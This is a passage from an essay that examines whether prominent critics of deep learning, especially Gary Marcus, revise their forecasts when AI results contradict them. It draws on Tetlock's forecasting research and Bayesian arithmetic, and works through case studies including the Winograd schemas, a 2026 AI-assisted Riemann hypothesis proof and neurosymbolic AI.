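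Laboratory evidence for dissonance is also weaker than the theory's fame suggests. In a 2024 experiment across 39 laboratories, Vaidis and colleagues had people write essays against their own opinions. Writing the essays shifted their attitudes, but whether they had felt free to refuse made no detectable difference. The theory predicts a larger shift in people who felt free to refuse, because people have less to justify when someone else made them do it.

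### Hiding a change of mind

A person may also understand new evidence and still have a reason to hide its effect on their views. The economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole modeled this in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996). In their model, managers receive private information about a project and adjust their investments over time. Outsiders cannot see the information, so they judge a manager's ability from the adjustments.

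A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a project's value varies around its expected level with a standard deviation of 1. Two managers each get an imperfect reading of it this year and another next year. If the error in each reading has variance s, an honest manager's first revision of the estimate has variance 1/(1 + s), and the second has variance s/((1 + s)(2 + s)). For an able manager with s = 0.1, the estimate typically moves by 0.95 this year and only 0.21 next year. For a weaker manager with s = 1, it moves by 0.71 and then 0.41.

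An able manager responds more strongly to new information at first, because good information deserves more weight, and less strongly later, because the early estimate was already close. Outsiders who know this will take a large early response as a sign of talent and a large late one as a sign of poor earlier judgment. Managers who care about their reputations therefore overreact to what they learn early in their careers and underreact later. An experienced manager may know that the plan should change and still leave it mostly as it is.

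Under the model, a critic with twenty years of published warnings would be slow to revise them in public, while newcomers would overreact, perhaps by hailing every new system as a revolution. The model fits critics only loosely, because readers eventually find out whether a forecast came true and may value candor more than consistency. Admitting an error could then improve a critic's reputation.

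### Tetlock's forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people whose situation was closer to a public critic's, because they commented on politics and economics for a living. He recruited 284 of them for a project that lasted almost 20 years and became the book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question was how likely a government was to lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election. The experts did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, but barely better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances. They did worse than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue, which is the assumption critics reject when they predict that deep learning will hit a wall.

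The experts were also too sure of themselves. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

Famous experts were not more accurate than others. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who summarized Tetlock's book as finding that the better known and more often quoted the experts were, the less reliable their guesses were likely to be. Tetlock is more cautious in *The problem with punditry*, writing that his results put the skeptics about famous pundits "closer to the truth."

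In a passage of his book that Stafforini reproduces, Tetlock reports modest correlations: experts who weighed arguments on both sides were less overconfident (0.37) and received less media attention (0.28). The second figure means that a balanced style accounts for only about 8% of the variation in media exposure. Tetlock thinks the influence runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, quotes his suggestion that experts, media and audience are in a "symbiotic triangle," each getting something it wants from the others.

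Tetlock measured how much experts changed their minds after a surprise. He had asked them in advance how likely various outcomes would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. From their answers, he calculated how far an unexpected outcome should shift their beliefs. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who combine many smaller ideas foxes. Collins reports that foxes shifted their beliefs about 59% as far as they should have, and hedgehogs 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs shifted theirs in the wrong direction. Critics known for a single thesis look more like hedgehogs, but so do enthusiasts who expect scaling to solve everything.

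The experts also had explanations for their failed forecasts. Tetlock's book describes seven, and each of them is sometimes fair.

| Defense | What the forecaster claims | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions never held | The forecast depended on something that did not happen | The original forecast included the condition |
| Outside shock | An event beyond the theory's scope changed the result | The theory clearly did not cover such events |
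| Almost right | The predicted outcome nearly happened | Separate evidence shows how close it came |
| Only the timing was off | The outcome is still on its way | The forecaster now gives a deadline and accepts it |
| Nobody could have known | The subject is too unpredictable | The forecaster becomes less confident about future forecasts too |
| The right mistake | The opposite error would have done more harm | The forecaster had presented the statement as a precaution |
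| Bad luck | An unlikely outcome happened | Events the forecaster calls unlikely do turn out to be rare |

A critic might say that AI companies got past the wall only by adding reasoning training and tools to their models. This is a good defense if the critic had predicted a limit to pure scaling, but a poor one if they had said the technology itself had peaked.

Tetlock tested these excuses by adjusting his scoring to give hedgehogs credit for having made the right mistake, but they still did worse than foxes. Collins notes that experts often said their own failed forecasts had been nearly right, but almost none made the same allowance for a rival. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. In an earlier paper, from 1998, Tetlock found that experts who relied heavily on such defenses hardly lowered their confidence after a failed forecast, while the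 others did.

An even-handed reader would allow both sides the same defenses. If a critic can say that only the timing of the predicted wall was wrong, an executive who promised driverless cars by 2020 can say the same about the cars.

### Scientists and contrary results

Professional researchers have careers invested in their ideas, but some evidence suggests that they still revise their beliefs when results contradict them. For *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid and colleagues asked research psychologists to estimate the size of various psychological effects before and after four large projects repeated the original experiments. The psychologists changed their estimates about as much as they had predicted they would, but less than they should have if they trusted the new results.

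McDiarmid's team found no sign that psychologists with a personal investment in an effect were slower to update their beliefs, or that psychologists became more critical of a replication when criticism would have protected their beliefs. This counts against the simple theory that anyone with a stake resists the facts. But the psychologists were answering a survey, so they didn't have to tell an audience of their own that they had been wrong. Probably few of them were as closely identified with one effect as the best-known critics are with the prediction of a wall.

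In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After these deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

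"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" takes its title from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new ideas win when their opponents die. But Azoulay and his coauthors counted papers and did not measure what the star scientists had believed. Few of the stars could have blocked rivals through journals or funding committees. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader, who may have been willing to listen. The study is therefore better evidence of a famous scientist's effect on other people than of the scientist's own judgment. Critics of deep learning have had less of this influence, since the companies they criticize kept growing.

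### How far a belief should fall

To say that someone has moved too little, one needs to know how far they should have moved. Tetlock used Bayes' rule, which takes a simple form when the belief is written as odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if there is a plateau ÷ chance of the result if there is none)

Suppose a critic is 90% sure that AI progress has reached a plateau, which is odds of 9 to 1. Four impressive results then appear, each four times as likely if there is no plateau as if there is one. Each result divides the odds by 4, so together they divide them by 256, leaving odds of about 0.035 to 1. The critic's belief in a plateau should fall to about 3%.

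By the same calculation, a sincere critic who began at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, would end at 28%. Another critic might begin at 90% but find fault with every result and treat each as only 1.2 times likelier if there is no plateau than if there is one. That critic would end at 81%.

| Results so far | Starts at 90%, counts each result fully | Starts at 99%, counts each fully | Starts at 99.9%, counts each fully | Starts at 90%, counts each as 1.2 |
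|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 96% | 99.6% | 88% |
| 2 | 36% | 86% | 98% | 86% |
| 3 | 12% | 61% | 94% | 84% |
| 4 | 3% | 28% | 80% | 81% |
| 8 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% | 68% |

After four results, a sincere critic who began at 99.9% is almost exactly where the dismissive one is, so slow change alone does not prove bias. Four more results of the same strength would separate the two, leaving the sincere critic at 2% and the dismissive one at 68%. Even a sincere critic needs an exceptionally good reason to claim 99.9% certainty, because Tetlock's experts were wrong about 30% of the time when they felt 90% sure.

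Tetlock's figures give a rough idea of how far people would ordinarily move in the same example. A hedgehog who made 19% of the move from 90% to 3% would end at about 74%, and a fox who made 59% of it would end at about 39%. Even the fox, the better forecaster, would still be well above the 3% that the arithmetic supports.

The factor of 4 also needs defending. If all four results came from tests whose questions had leaked into the training data, the later ones would add very little to the first, and a critic would be right to count them as weak evidence. The factor also depends on what the critic means by "plateau." A critic who claims only that pure scaling will plateau might reasonably not change their view at all after a high score from a model that uses tools.

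### Telling the explanations apart

A strong prior belief is the easiest alternative explanation to check, provided the critic stated a probability beforehand. The sincere critics in the example all divide their odds by 4 after each result, whatever odds they start with. A critic biased against the results divides them by less. The best evidence would come from asking critics before a test how likely a high score would be with and without a plateau, then asking for their new probability of a plateau afterward. Marcus gave no probabilities for a wall in either his 2018 paper or his 2022 essay, so nobody can do this calculation for either one now.

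How a critic defines a claim affects which evidence is relevant to it. A critic whose claim is about pure scaling can set aside the successes of models that use tools, but should then set aside those models' failures too. Excluding only the unwelcome results biases the assessment, whether or not the critic realizes it. Readers can check for this by comparing the original claim with the examples the critic cites later, without knowing the critic's motives.

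When a famous critic is slow to update on evidence, it is hard to tell whether fame caused the slowness or whether stubborn people are more likely to become famous critics. Kelly describes a similar problem in research on religious groups, where scholars who look back at failed prophecies mostly find the groups that survived. If selection is the whole explanation, the critic should have been just as slow to update before becoming famous, and should be just as slow on subjects unrelated to AI. If commitment matters, the critic should have become slower after their reputation came to depend on the forecast, and mainly on that subject. Researchers who were equally skeptical at the start but never built an audience would make a useful comparison.

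If critics are responding to audience pressure, what they say in public should differ from what they believe in private. A critic who is managing readers' reactions, like the experienced manager in Prendergast and Stole's model, would give different odds in an anonymous survey or a confidential bet, whereas one who has persuaded himself would give the same odds everywhere. If a newsletter's forecasts became more extreme after it began charging readers, that could also be evidence of audience pressure. The comparison would have to use the forecasts themselves rather than their tone.

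Long experience can also make a person slower to recognize new evidence, even with no reputation at stake. In a 2015 master class for Edge, Tetlock described an experiment in which a picture of a dog gradually emerges from scattered patches. People who watch from the beginning recognize the dog later than people who join halfway through, because they have already settled on wrong guesses. A critic who formed a view of neural networks in the 1990s might have the same trouble with LLMs. If so, researchers of the same generation who never took a public position should be equally slow to recognize new evidence.

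An experiment could test for bias more directly. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, describe the standard method, which gives people reports that are as alike as possible except for which side the result favors. Researchers could tell some critics that a model had passed a benchmark and tell others that it had failed the same one, then compare the two groups' opinions of the benchmark. But there are perhaps a dozen prominent critics, too few for a reliable comparison, and most would recognize a real benchmark. The critics' dated statements are more useful, especially where a critic named a test before a model passed it.

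## Changing the standard after a result

AI developers and enthusiasts often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by asking for something harder after a model does what the critics said it could not do. Anyone can check this accusation by comparing a critic's dated statements from before and after the result.

### A test for a goalpost shift

Someone shifts the goalposts when a system meets a standard they set and they replace it with a harder or different one without saying so. To show this, an accuser has to find the earlier standard in the person's own words, with a date. They also have to check that a system met the standard as written, including any conditions, and that the person's later statements don't acknowledge this. Someone who admits that a machine passed their test, and explains why they now think the test was flawed, has changed the standard openly.

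Many accusations that a critic has changed the standard fail because they mistake an example for a standard. Writing that a program cannot add up three trophies only reports a failure. A critic sets a standard by writing that a program able to add up trophies would understand numbers, and then owes readers an explanation when a program succeeds.

This test favors vague critics. A critic who never says what would change their mind has no stated standard to change, so they can pass the test while making claims that no result could refute.

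### The questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

In January 2020, Marcus published an essay on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the previous year. He gave the model the beginnings of simple sentences and printed its absurd continuations. That August, after GPT-3 came out, he and Davis did the same with it in MIT Technology Review and concluded that "you can never really trust what it says."

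In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave 15 of the failed questions to a newer version of GPT-3, keeping the original wording. For the GPT-2 questions, he also tried similar examples of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's. The table shows eight of the 15.

| Question | Answer in 2020 | Answer in 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | GPT-2: five | Three | Right |
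| One cookie on each of four plates | GPT-2: 24 cookies | Four | Right |
| Where are the keys I left in a pub? | GPT-2: in a tower in England | In my purse | Wrong |
| I grew up in Trenton and speak fluent … | GPT-2: Spanish | Spanish | Debatable |
| The dining table is too wide for the doorway | GPT-3: cut the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Right |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a bathing suit is clean | GPT-3: wear the bathing suit to court | Wear it, though it is normally inappropriate | Half right |
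| Where are the clothes I left at the dry cleaner's? | GPT-3: "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
| I stirred my lemonade with a cigarette | GPT-3: a man founds a cremation association | The ash made it more bitter | Right |

By Alexander's marking, the newer model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, depending on how strict one is, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 questions. He defended some of the other answers, arguing that "Spanish" is a sensible guess for the language a person from Trenton speaks fluently, because Americans who mention being fluent in a language usually mean one other than English. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English. But he overstated his result when he wrote that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two," since by his own marking at least 3.5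 of the 15 remained unsolved.

*What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus's reply to Alexander, describes a flaw that Davis found in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only the questions that the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvements but not new mistakes. A model with a random 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will miss about 50. If the same model is asked those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, as if half its faults had been fixed. When Davis tried the full set of questions from the Technology Review article, he found fewer wild answers and some corrections, but also some new mistakes. Alexander's figures therefore probably exaggerate the improvement, though Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly.

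The retest is also weaker evidence that size solved the "flubs" than Alexander's title implies. Marcus identified the newer version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback, and some of the gain could have come from that training.

Marcus did not move the goalposts in this case, because he had not set a standard with these questions. In January 2020 he took GPT-2's failures as a sign that "it is time to consider investing in different approaches," but he did not promise to reconsider if a later model got the questions right. He also acknowledged in 2022 that several of the examples had not "stood the test of time."

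Marcus defended himself by saying that "the overall goalposts have remained the same" since *Rebooting AI*, which he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2. He wanted systems that reliably understand the physical and social world, and he judged that there had been "zero qualitative change." That goal is consistent, but he did not say how rare mistakes must be for him to consider it met. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning, though it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make the model fail.

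Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Almost any system would fail this standard if people looked hard enough for mistakes. If a model gets one answer in a thousand wrong, someone who asks it 3,000 questions has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Marcus did not change his standard, but it could not be used to distinguish a fairly good model from an excellent one.

Alexander did not claim that the corrected answers proved Marcus wrong. He compared the situation to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A programmer could fix its silly habits one at a time without making it intelligent, and a critic who listed those habits would still be right about the larger point. But general training fixed many of GPT-3's mistakes together, unless OpenAI had added some of the examples to the training data, as Marcus suspected it might have. Such broad improvement is some evidence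 that the mistakes did not all come from a missing component.

### What Marcus said would change his mind

Alexander continued the argument in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He estimated that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, though he called the estimate irresponsible because brains and neural networks do not match up neatly. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and GPT-3 a thousand times smaller. GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better than GPT-2, so he did not see how its remaining failures could show that a brain-sized model would fail too.

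He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that the child had every part of the brain that adults have and was presumably doing what adults do, only less well.

Marcus saw the errors as signs of a missing ability to model the world, while Alexander thought this ability might emerge from better pattern-matching. Comparing two models could not settle the disagreement. In Alexander's hypothetical example, one model scores 20% on a test and the next scores 40%, but later models might reach 100% or level off at 50%.

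In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that Alexander had him saying the failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end, when he had only called them evidence. Alexander's post now says "provide evidence." The wording matters when judging whether a critic has changed his standard, because a critic who never claimed proof can't have retreated from that claim.

In the same post, Marcus gave one of his clearest statements of what would change his mind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked which tasks even a GPT-10 would fail if developers added no new ideas. Marcus answered that if GPT-10 were just a bigger GPT-3 and could read whole novels, watch whole movies, answer subtle questions about the characters and "tell us when to laugh," he would post a video admitting he had been wrong. He also put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, against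 Alexander's 60%, and the chance that AI will have to include symbols at 80%, against Alexander's 34%.

No system has met that standard as Marcus wrote it, because today's leading models differ from GPT-3 in more than size. He can fairly say that they do not satisfy his condition, however well they understand a novel, because he stated it in advance and his 2022 essay was also mainly about scaling. But developers now routinely combine scaling with other methods, so they may never build the model he described, and he may never have to make the video.

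### The Winograd schemas

Davis had helped set a real standard, unlike Marcus with his GPT-2 questions. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. People find this easy, apparently because they know how objects fit inside one another.

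In its strongest form, the claim of Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern's 2012 paper, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, was that anything able to answer a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense we usually reserve for people. Marcus had no part in that paper, but he wrote approvingly of Levesque's approach in The New Yorker in 2013.

The best program in a 2016 contest answered 58% of its questions correctly. By 2019, pretrained language models given further training on similar questions were scoring above 90%.

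Davis and Marcus responded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which they wrote with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Morgenstern. They accepted that machines had beaten the test but argued that it had turned out to be a poor measure of common sense.

Good independent evidence supports that argument. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed that the usual scoring was too lenient because it treated the two sentences of a pair as separate questions. A program that always answers "the trophy" gets half the questions right without understanding either sentence, but it scores zero if it has to get both right to earn a point. Even a program that answers 90% of the separate sentences correctly gets only 80% of the pairs right if each mistake falls in a different pair. Under this stricter scoring, and without extra training on similar questions, popular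 language models did no better than chance.

Some of the questions also contained hints. One describes a tree that crashes through a roof and asks what the speaker must now get "repaired." A program can pick the roof just because people often write about repairing roofs. The 2012 paper had anticipated this problem and called for questions that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text could answer reliably. Questions like the roof one did not meet that condition. However, a language model is a much more elaborate statistical system than the condition seems to have been written for, so it is debatable how far the condition excuses the result as a whole.

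People doubted this test before a machine passed it, which removes one reason to suspect a goalpost shift. In 2018, when the best programs still scored far below 90%, Paul Trichelair and colleagues reported that 37 of the 273 standard questions contained word associations that could give the answer away.

Davis, Marcus and their coauthors did not move the goalposts in the Winograd case either. The standard was clear, machines met it, and the critics acknowledged the defeat in the title of their paper. It was also reasonable for them to give less weight to the pass than to the earlier failures, because failing an easy test can show that a program lacks common sense, but passing one cannot show that it has any. But by retiring the test they gave up a claim with a clear threshold, and in arguing that the test was flawed, they did not specify which result would now persuade them.

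### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Winograd paper came out more than three years after machines beat the test, but Marcus responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within two days. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, published on November 22, 2026, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing." He then argued that people were misreading it. He said that a gifted mathematician had guided the AI throughout, that the proof was 250,000 pages long, and that, as far as he had heard, it had not yet produced new techniques. He compared the result to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, over Garry Kasparov.

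These points could all be correct, and Marcus would still have raised the standard if he had earlier asked for less.

Marcus was right that Alpöge had done much more than type in a request. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says that he had Claude combining two ideas from a simpler setting and "guided us to the right situation." But he adds that Claude then "began to leave me in awe" and "far outpaced me near the finish line." Marcus wrote that the mathematician "drove a deeply collaborative process," which fits the beginning of that account better than the end. Alpöge admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics that the later steps depend on.

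Marcus also wrote that the work took place "over a period of months." Alpöge said that he and Claude had been working together in recent months, but on a broad range of mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that the timeline for this proof began with a result from OpenAI on October 6 and ended on November 16, just under six weeks later.

Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason to treat his praise with some caution. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) does not know how much of Alpöge's success reflects his skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, but expects that it is "surely some of both." Marcus added that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone. Nobody had tested that, and one success with a human guide doesn't show what either could have done without the other.

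The point about length soon became much weaker. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on November 23, the day after Marcus's post, Alpöge called the 250,000-page figure a "joke." The document was about 60,000 pages long. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines of Lean, compared with some 17 million in the original. At 50 lines to a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and passed every check.

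Marcus could not have known any of this on November 22, and he had taken the page count from Alpöge. But the first version of a computer-generated proof was weak evidence of how long the proof needed to be, and Alpöge had said in the announcement that he expected others to simplify it massively.

Marcus had less support for his remark that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. In the announcement Marcus linked to, Alpöge calls one of the two starting ideas "new and shocking" and describes a surprising suggestion from Claude. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which are a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, so the primes up to a million would take about a thousand.

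Other mathematicians have not yet decided how useful these ideas are, because they still cannot follow the whole argument. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. Marcus was therefore right that the proof had not yet yielded any general lessons about how to do mathematics.

The comparison with Deep Blue is about how far the achievement will carry over to other work. Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude also writes software and prose, so it is not a special-purpose machine in the same sense. Marcus has a better case if the comparison is with the method. Lean can check every step of a proof, and it draws on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people built over years. Medicine and business have nothing equivalent. (Marcus also calls Lean a symbolic system, which makes the proof partly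 a success for the kind of AI he favors.)

Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who accepts much the same description of the method but draws a more alarming conclusion. Yudkowsky expects the method to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. The disagreement is largely about how much valuable work a machine can check, which a proof in pure mathematics cannot settle.

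Other mathematicians have used similar comparisons to make the opposite point. In September, Scientific American quoted Tristan Buckmaster calling an earlier AI result, on the equations of fluid motion, "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." He meant that mathematicians needed to stop and discuss where to go next. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers to compare the proof with Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 and which human experts first found baffling and later admired.

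To show that Marcus moved the goalposts, one would need an earlier statement from him about what such a proof would mean. Häggström (2026) describes a possible one in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writing that in September 2024 Marcus chastised an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting the ambition of having AI solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus may have meant that AI would not be able to do it, which would be a failed forecast that his November post should have mentioned. Or he may have meant that OpenAI was advertising abilities its products did not have, which would have been a fair complaint about marketing in 2024 that the proof would not refute. On either reading, he did not promise to change his mind if AI succeeded.

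The November post links to another remark from 2024, in which Marcus says he predicted that methods relying on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. He cited a forecast he believes came true and left out the September remark, which looks worse for him. That makes his record look better, but it does not replace one standard with another.

His other earlier statements do not set a standard for this result either. In May 2022 he proposed a $100,000 bet on AGI to Elon Musk, and one of the five tasks he listed was converting arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Alpöge and Claude did something related on a huge scale, but they converted a new argument of their own rather than any proof a tester might pick from the literature. On October 7, 2026, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, Marcus (2026)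 wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system behind them "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or merely a clever use of Lean with no wider value. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed enough to tell. Six weeks later he leaned toward the narrower reading of Claude's success, but that judgment was about a different system from a different company.

Other people did treat this theorem as a test. According to Häggström, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet." Sutherland has since helped to verify the proof. Yudkowsky says people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge. Marcus is not bound by other people's standards, and he was not unusual in being surprised. Häggström reports that only days before the announcement, the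 forecasting site Metaculus put the likely date of a proof at 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

Marcus's claim that pure scaling will not produce AGI is also consistent with the proof, since Claude worked with a human expert and a proof checker. The proof is harder to reconcile with the cautious suggestion in his 2022 essay that larger models were faltering on reasoning. Developers have since used other methods besides scaling, so the proof does not show that he was wrong about the models of that time, but reasoning clearly did not remain an obstacle for AI systems in general.

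It is impossible to tell whether Marcus changed his standard on the Riemann hypothesis. If his 2024 complaint meant that AI would not prove it at all, his 2026 emphasis on the human who helped would be a change, because he did not mention that he had once expected less. If he was objecting only to OpenAI's publicity, he had not set a standard for the proof to meet.

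## Counting a success as support for the critic

When Marcus pointed out that Lean is a symbolic system, he accepted that Claude had succeeded and claimed part of the success for the approach he recommends. He could do this without raising any standard. He has treated many of the most successful AI systems since 2024 the same way, and whether that is fair depends on how much their symbolic components contributed.

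### The argument and its examples

Marcus made the argument most fully in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He repeated that neural networks generalize badly, and added that symbolic systems generalize well but do not learn. Since 2023 OpenAI has let some of its models write and run programs in Python, a programming language and therefore a symbolic system. Models with such tools often do better than models without them. Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam when it could use tools. Marcus concluded that the companies had vindicated neurosymbolic AI while still crediting scaling.

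Marcus had a real opponent in Hinton, who told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside," and mocked hybrid systems as a needless compromise between old and new engines. A Python interpreter is such a program, and it helps, so Marcus was right about this and Hinton was wrong.

Marcus had a strong example a year earlier. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model, which suggests ideas, with a symbolic engine that works out what follows from them. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. DeepMind had described AlphaGeometry as neuro-symbolic, so Marcus (2024) could fairly use the term in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry,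 ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. He also noted as a weakness that people had translated the problems into formal mathematics by hand.

In the same post he wrote that generative AI had reached a plateau and that "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI." The two statements make each other harder to refute. If ordinary language models stall, the plateau is real, and if a system improves, it may turn out to be a hybrid, which wouldn't contradict the plateau claim.

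Marcus's boldest example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. After its source code leaked in the spring of 2026, he wrote a post about it titled *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He had found a 3,167-line component that he described as largely "a big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting." He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." On X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

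These figures show that Claude Code contains a great deal of ordinary software, as most commercial products do, but not what made it good. Finding out would require running the newest model in a bare-bones program and an older model in the full one. If most of the improvement comes from changing the model, the network deserves most of the credit. Marcus reported neither comparison, and in a postscript he called the symbolic code "a mess," which makes it a less likely source of the biggest advance in years.

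Marcus had better evidence soon afterward. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes an experiment at Tufts University by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, who had robots try to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. One system combined a neural network for recognizing patterns with a symbolic planner. With three blocks, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never finished. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. The comparison was direct, and the hybrid clearly did better because of its symbolic component. However, as Marcus acknowledges, the researchers built the system for this purpose, whereas he wants one that can work out for itself what each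 new problem requires.

### A narrow and a broad definition

"Neurosymbolic" can mean very different things. In *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Nature feature that Scientific American republished in 2025, Nicola Jones calls the definition "blurry," and Marcus tells her that the term covers "a very large universe."

On a narrow definition, a system is neurosymbolic if its developers built in explicit rules or a search procedure that does part of the reasoning. AlphaGeometry qualifies because of its deduction engine. On a broad definition, any neural network that uses ordinary software qualifies, including a chatbot that can run Python. Marcus did not invent the broad definition to rescue his forecast. He had already counted AlphaGo as a hybrid in 2022, and he quotes Chollet, who wrote in 2024 that combining a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic.

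The broad definition can cover a lot, though. In February 2025 Marcus wrote "Neurosymbolic for the win!" about R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. For some kinds of problems, a program with fixed rules decided which answers were right. DeepSeek used this program only during training, and R1 did not use it to answer users' questions.

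If checking a model's answers by fixed rules during training makes it neurosymbolic, it is hard to exclude the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its training software also compared each output with the correct label by a fixed rule. R1's answers to mathematics and programming problems were harder to check, but the difference is one of degree. Marcus treated networks like the 2012 classifier as plain deep learning in his 2018 paper.

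His treatment of GPT-4 raises the same problem. In the July 2025 essay he calls GPT-2 a pure LLM but doubts that GPT-4 was one, because he suspects its safety guardrails included symbolic filters. A filter that blocks forbidden requests does not help a model reason, yet its presence would make GPT-4's reasoning count as a hybrid's achievement.

The table applies both definitions to the main cases, including two that the rest of this section examines.

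| System | Symbolic part | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | An engine that deduces geometric facts | Yes | Yes |
| Tufts robot, 2026 | A planner that chooses the moves | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Rules that mark answers during training | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's o3 with Python, 2025 | An interpreter that runs programs the model writes | Borderline | Yes |
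| Claude Code, 2026 | Tools and a large program around the model | Borderline | Yes |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model, 2025 | None that OpenAI has described | No | Only if long reasoning counts as symbolic search |
| OpenAI's October 2026 proofs | Lean checks for 42% of the results | Unclear, because the model may have used tools | Yes, at least for the checked proofs |

Marcus's forecast came true under the broad definition, but it was modest. An anonymous commenter in the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* objected that if a Python interpreter counts as a victory for Marcus's paradigm, "major AI companies have been 'winning' since 2022." Under the narrow definition, the forecast is bolder and has a mixed record.

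Marcus's original claim was narrower still. In *The Algebraic Mind* he argued that the internal workings of a mind require variables, structured representations and a way to tell individuals from kinds. A network's use of Python doesn't show whether the network itself contains variables, just as a person's use of a calculator doesn't show whether the brain does.

### The 2025 Olympiad

Later in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had scored 35 points out of 42 at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Contestants write proofs, often several pages long, for six problems. Both systems solved the first five.

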